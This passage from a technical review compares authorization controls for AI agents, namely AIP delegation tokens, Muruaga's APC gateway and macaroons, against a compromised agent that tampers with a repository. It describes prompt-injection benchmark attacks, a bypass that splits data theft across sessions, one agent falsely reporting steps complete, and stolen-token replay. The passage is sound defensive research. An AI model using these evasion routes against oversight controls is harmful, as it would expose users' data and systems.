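The service checks every block, so a later block can remove a tool or bring the expiry forward but cannot add a tool. The first block limits how many times agents may delegate further. Each delegation must include a statement of its purpose, for use in later audits, but AIP requires only that the statement isn't empty.

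AIP's recommended set of rules is too coarse to solve Hardy's problem. It covers the tool's name, a budget, the depth of delegation and the expiry time, but not the tool's arguments. A patcher that may call `replace_file` could therefore call it on `deploy.yml`. To prevent this, the developer would have to write a more detailed rule or offer a tool that can edit only manifests. The budget is also just a ceiling written into the token, and AIP doesn't add up what an agent spends over several calls.

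Prakash tested AIP with 600 attack attempts, 100 in each of six categories. Attackers tried to widen a scope, delegate too many times, use an expired token, present a token signed with the wrong key, leave the purpose empty, or alter the token. AIP rejected all 600. Plain signed JWTs stopped four of the categories but not excessive delegation or an empty purpose. AIP introduces the rules against those two, so the comparison provides little evidence of the rules' value. No test involved an agent that used a permitted tool for a harmful purpose.

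AIP adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340–380 bytes, and verifying a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with a real language model, AIP took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%. All of these tests ran on one machine.

### Limits on combinations and past actions

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain or APC, adds a memory of what agents have already done. A gateway outside the agents checks each action against six conditions:

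1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within the agent's scope and budget, and it doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to the current task and policy version.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for those exact parameters.
5. The gateway can record the action.
6. The action fits the task that the person or system starting the session declared.

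A scope has four parts: the permitted resources *R*, the permitted types of action *A*, the permitted classes of data *D*, and the forbidden combinations *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and it must follow the prohibitions in both. It also inherits the record of what its parent has spent, so the parent cannot get a new budget by delegating.

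Suppose *X* forbids reading private files and posting publicly in the same session. An agent may do either, but the gateway then refuses the other. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can lead to a forbidden outcome if *X* contains a necessary pair for every such outcome and the gateway checks actions one at a time. The proof relies on the gateway always refusing the second action of a pair. With longer ordered combinations, the gateway also catches an agent that copies a private file and then sends the copy.

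Combination limits work better against data theft than they do for the patching program. That program normally reads text from outsiders and then writes to a repository, so forbidding the combination would stop it from working. The declared task is more useful here. If it permits changes only to `requirements.txt`, the gateway refuses to change `deploy.yml`. But it also permits adding the false package to `requirements.txt`, so only the approval check could stop that change.

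Muruaga tested APC on three public benchmarks. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), he checked whether APC would block the attacker's action after a given history. For AgentDojo, he inserted the harmful call after a running agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark | Attack | Without APC | With APC |
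|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 1,054 cases | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, 400 attack tools | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, 609 pairs of task and attack | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The direct-harm cases most resemble the classifier's false package, because each surviving attack was a single harmful action within the agent's scope. About 308 of the 510 succeeded. Similarly, 14 of the 18 successful attacks on AgentDojo used the same type of action as the legitimate task.

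The results also depend heavily on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The restrictions also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points over 949 AgentDojo pairs, or by 8.6 with simulated human approval. The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of calls. Muruaga designed the attack policies and the configurations himself, and none of the three benchmarks tests one agent misleading another in a shared process.

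He also tried 24 attack variants written with full knowledge of APC, and it blocked 23. The other succeeded because it split the theft across two sessions, and APC starts a new history for each session. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, address a related weakness by restricting the permissions agents hold instead of checking their past actions. Their rules could let an agent hold permission to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both. The limits apply to all permissions under the same controlling identity, so a new grant doesn't reset them. Their reference version accepted 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected 40 unsafe ones, but Zhu and Wang had specified all 60 themselves.

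### What the same limits do to a stolen token

Of these remedies, only attenuation reliably limits a stolen token wherever the thief presents it. If the classifier takes the patcher's narrowed macaroon, it can change only `requirements.txt`, and only until 10:45. But Birgisson and colleagues intended macaroons as bearer credentials, so the classifier can replay the macaroon repeatedly within those limits. Prakash also concedes that an AIP token alone does not prevent replay before it expires.

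A caveat can restrict a macaroon to one network address, which stops an outsider from using it but not a classifier on the same machine. Madden notes that caveats can include OAuth's `cnf` field, which ties a token to a private key. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose that a service send the agent a random string to sign before accepting its narrowed token. As with DPoP, neither method stops a thief who can also use the key.

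| Remedy | Request to change `deploy.yml` | Request to add the false package | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow step | Blocked only if a required step is missing | Blocked only if a required step is missing | Keeps its full scope |
| Macaroon for one file | Blocked | Allowed | Works only for that file, until it expires |
| Gateway with a declared task | Blocked | Allowed unless a reviewer refuses it | Limited only if the thief must go through the gateway |

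Binding a token to a workflow step doesn't narrow its `repo:write` permission, so the token's protection comes from its short lifetime and its key. The gateway's limits apply to a thief only if GitHub rejects requests that bypass the gateway. Zhu and Wang's system goes further by issuing a single-use permit for each protected action.

These outcomes are inferred from the designs and depend on the attacker's level. At level 3, code in a shared process can falsely report that the workflow's earlier steps are complete. It cannot loosen a macaroon's caveats, because GitHub checks them. It also cannot loosen the gateway's rules if the gateway runs in another process. At level 4, an attacker who controls the machine can take the launcher's broad macaroon and use it instead of the narrow one.

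Stopping the false package requires checking what the change contains, which Muruaga leaves to other tools. The broker could compare the old and new versions of `requirements.txt` and refuse any edit that does more than raise a listed package to a version that osv.dev records as fixed. The classifier could then still cause an unnecessary upgrade, but it could not add the attacker's package.
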